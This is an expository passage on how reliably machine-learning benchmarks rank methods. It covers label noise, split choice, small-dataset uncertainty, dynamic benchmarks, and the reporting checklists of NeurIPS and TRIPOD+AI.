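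Rankings can survive wrong labels. By the earlier formula, with two classes and a fraction δ of labels wrong, a model with true accuracy a scores δ + (1 − 2δ)a. When 5% of labels are wrong, a two-point gap shrinks to 1.8 points but keeps its direction, and detecting it takes about 23% more test cases. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends collecting a single label for each case when annotators are unreliable. The money saved can go toward more cases. Rankings may not survive if the errors follow a pattern that one model learns and the other doesn't.

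Using the wrong kind of split can also change how methods rank. On two grouped datasets in *Beyond IID*, replacing grouped splits with random ones reversed the order of 26% and 20% of the pairs of methods (Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.49 and 0.60).

The ImageNet results also concern models that often differ by many points and are tested on tens of thousands of images. Small datasets rank methods much less reliably. In the earlier example of 10x10 cross-validation, the corrected standard error of a gain was 1.74 points. With that error, a method that is truly one point better than another would score higher about 72% of the time.

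Small benchmarks can still produce slow progress. Suppose that each new method is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than the current best, that researchers test each one on a different small dataset, and that the field adopts whichever method scores higher. After ten new methods, the field will have gained about 2.2 points on average, but the published gains will add up to about 8 points. A literature full of weak claims can therefore contain real improvement, which larger comparisons then confirm. In those comparisons, random forests, gradient boosting and foundation models have each moved ahead of the methods before them.

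It is also unclear what should replace fixed datasets. One proposal is the dynamic benchmark, which people keep extending with cases that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

### What checklists ask for

Conferences and journals have responded with reporting rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors must state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. They should also say which sources of variation the error bars cover, such as the split or the starting values, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Another question covers the data splits and how authors chose their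 settings.

These rules would remove much of the confusion over "±", but they would not show whether a gain is real. A paper can comply by reporting a standard deviation across five seeds on one fixed split, as long as it says so. It can also answer "No" if it gives a justification.

For medical prediction models, many journals refer authors to TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024. Under it, authors should report the dates and sources of their data, how they handled missing values, and performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. An author who followed it with the Pima data would have to explain the zeros. The checklist also lists clinical utility as something a study can measure, which is the closest it comes to Wagstaff's minimum demand that researchers state what their improvement in accuracy would mean for the problem the data came from.
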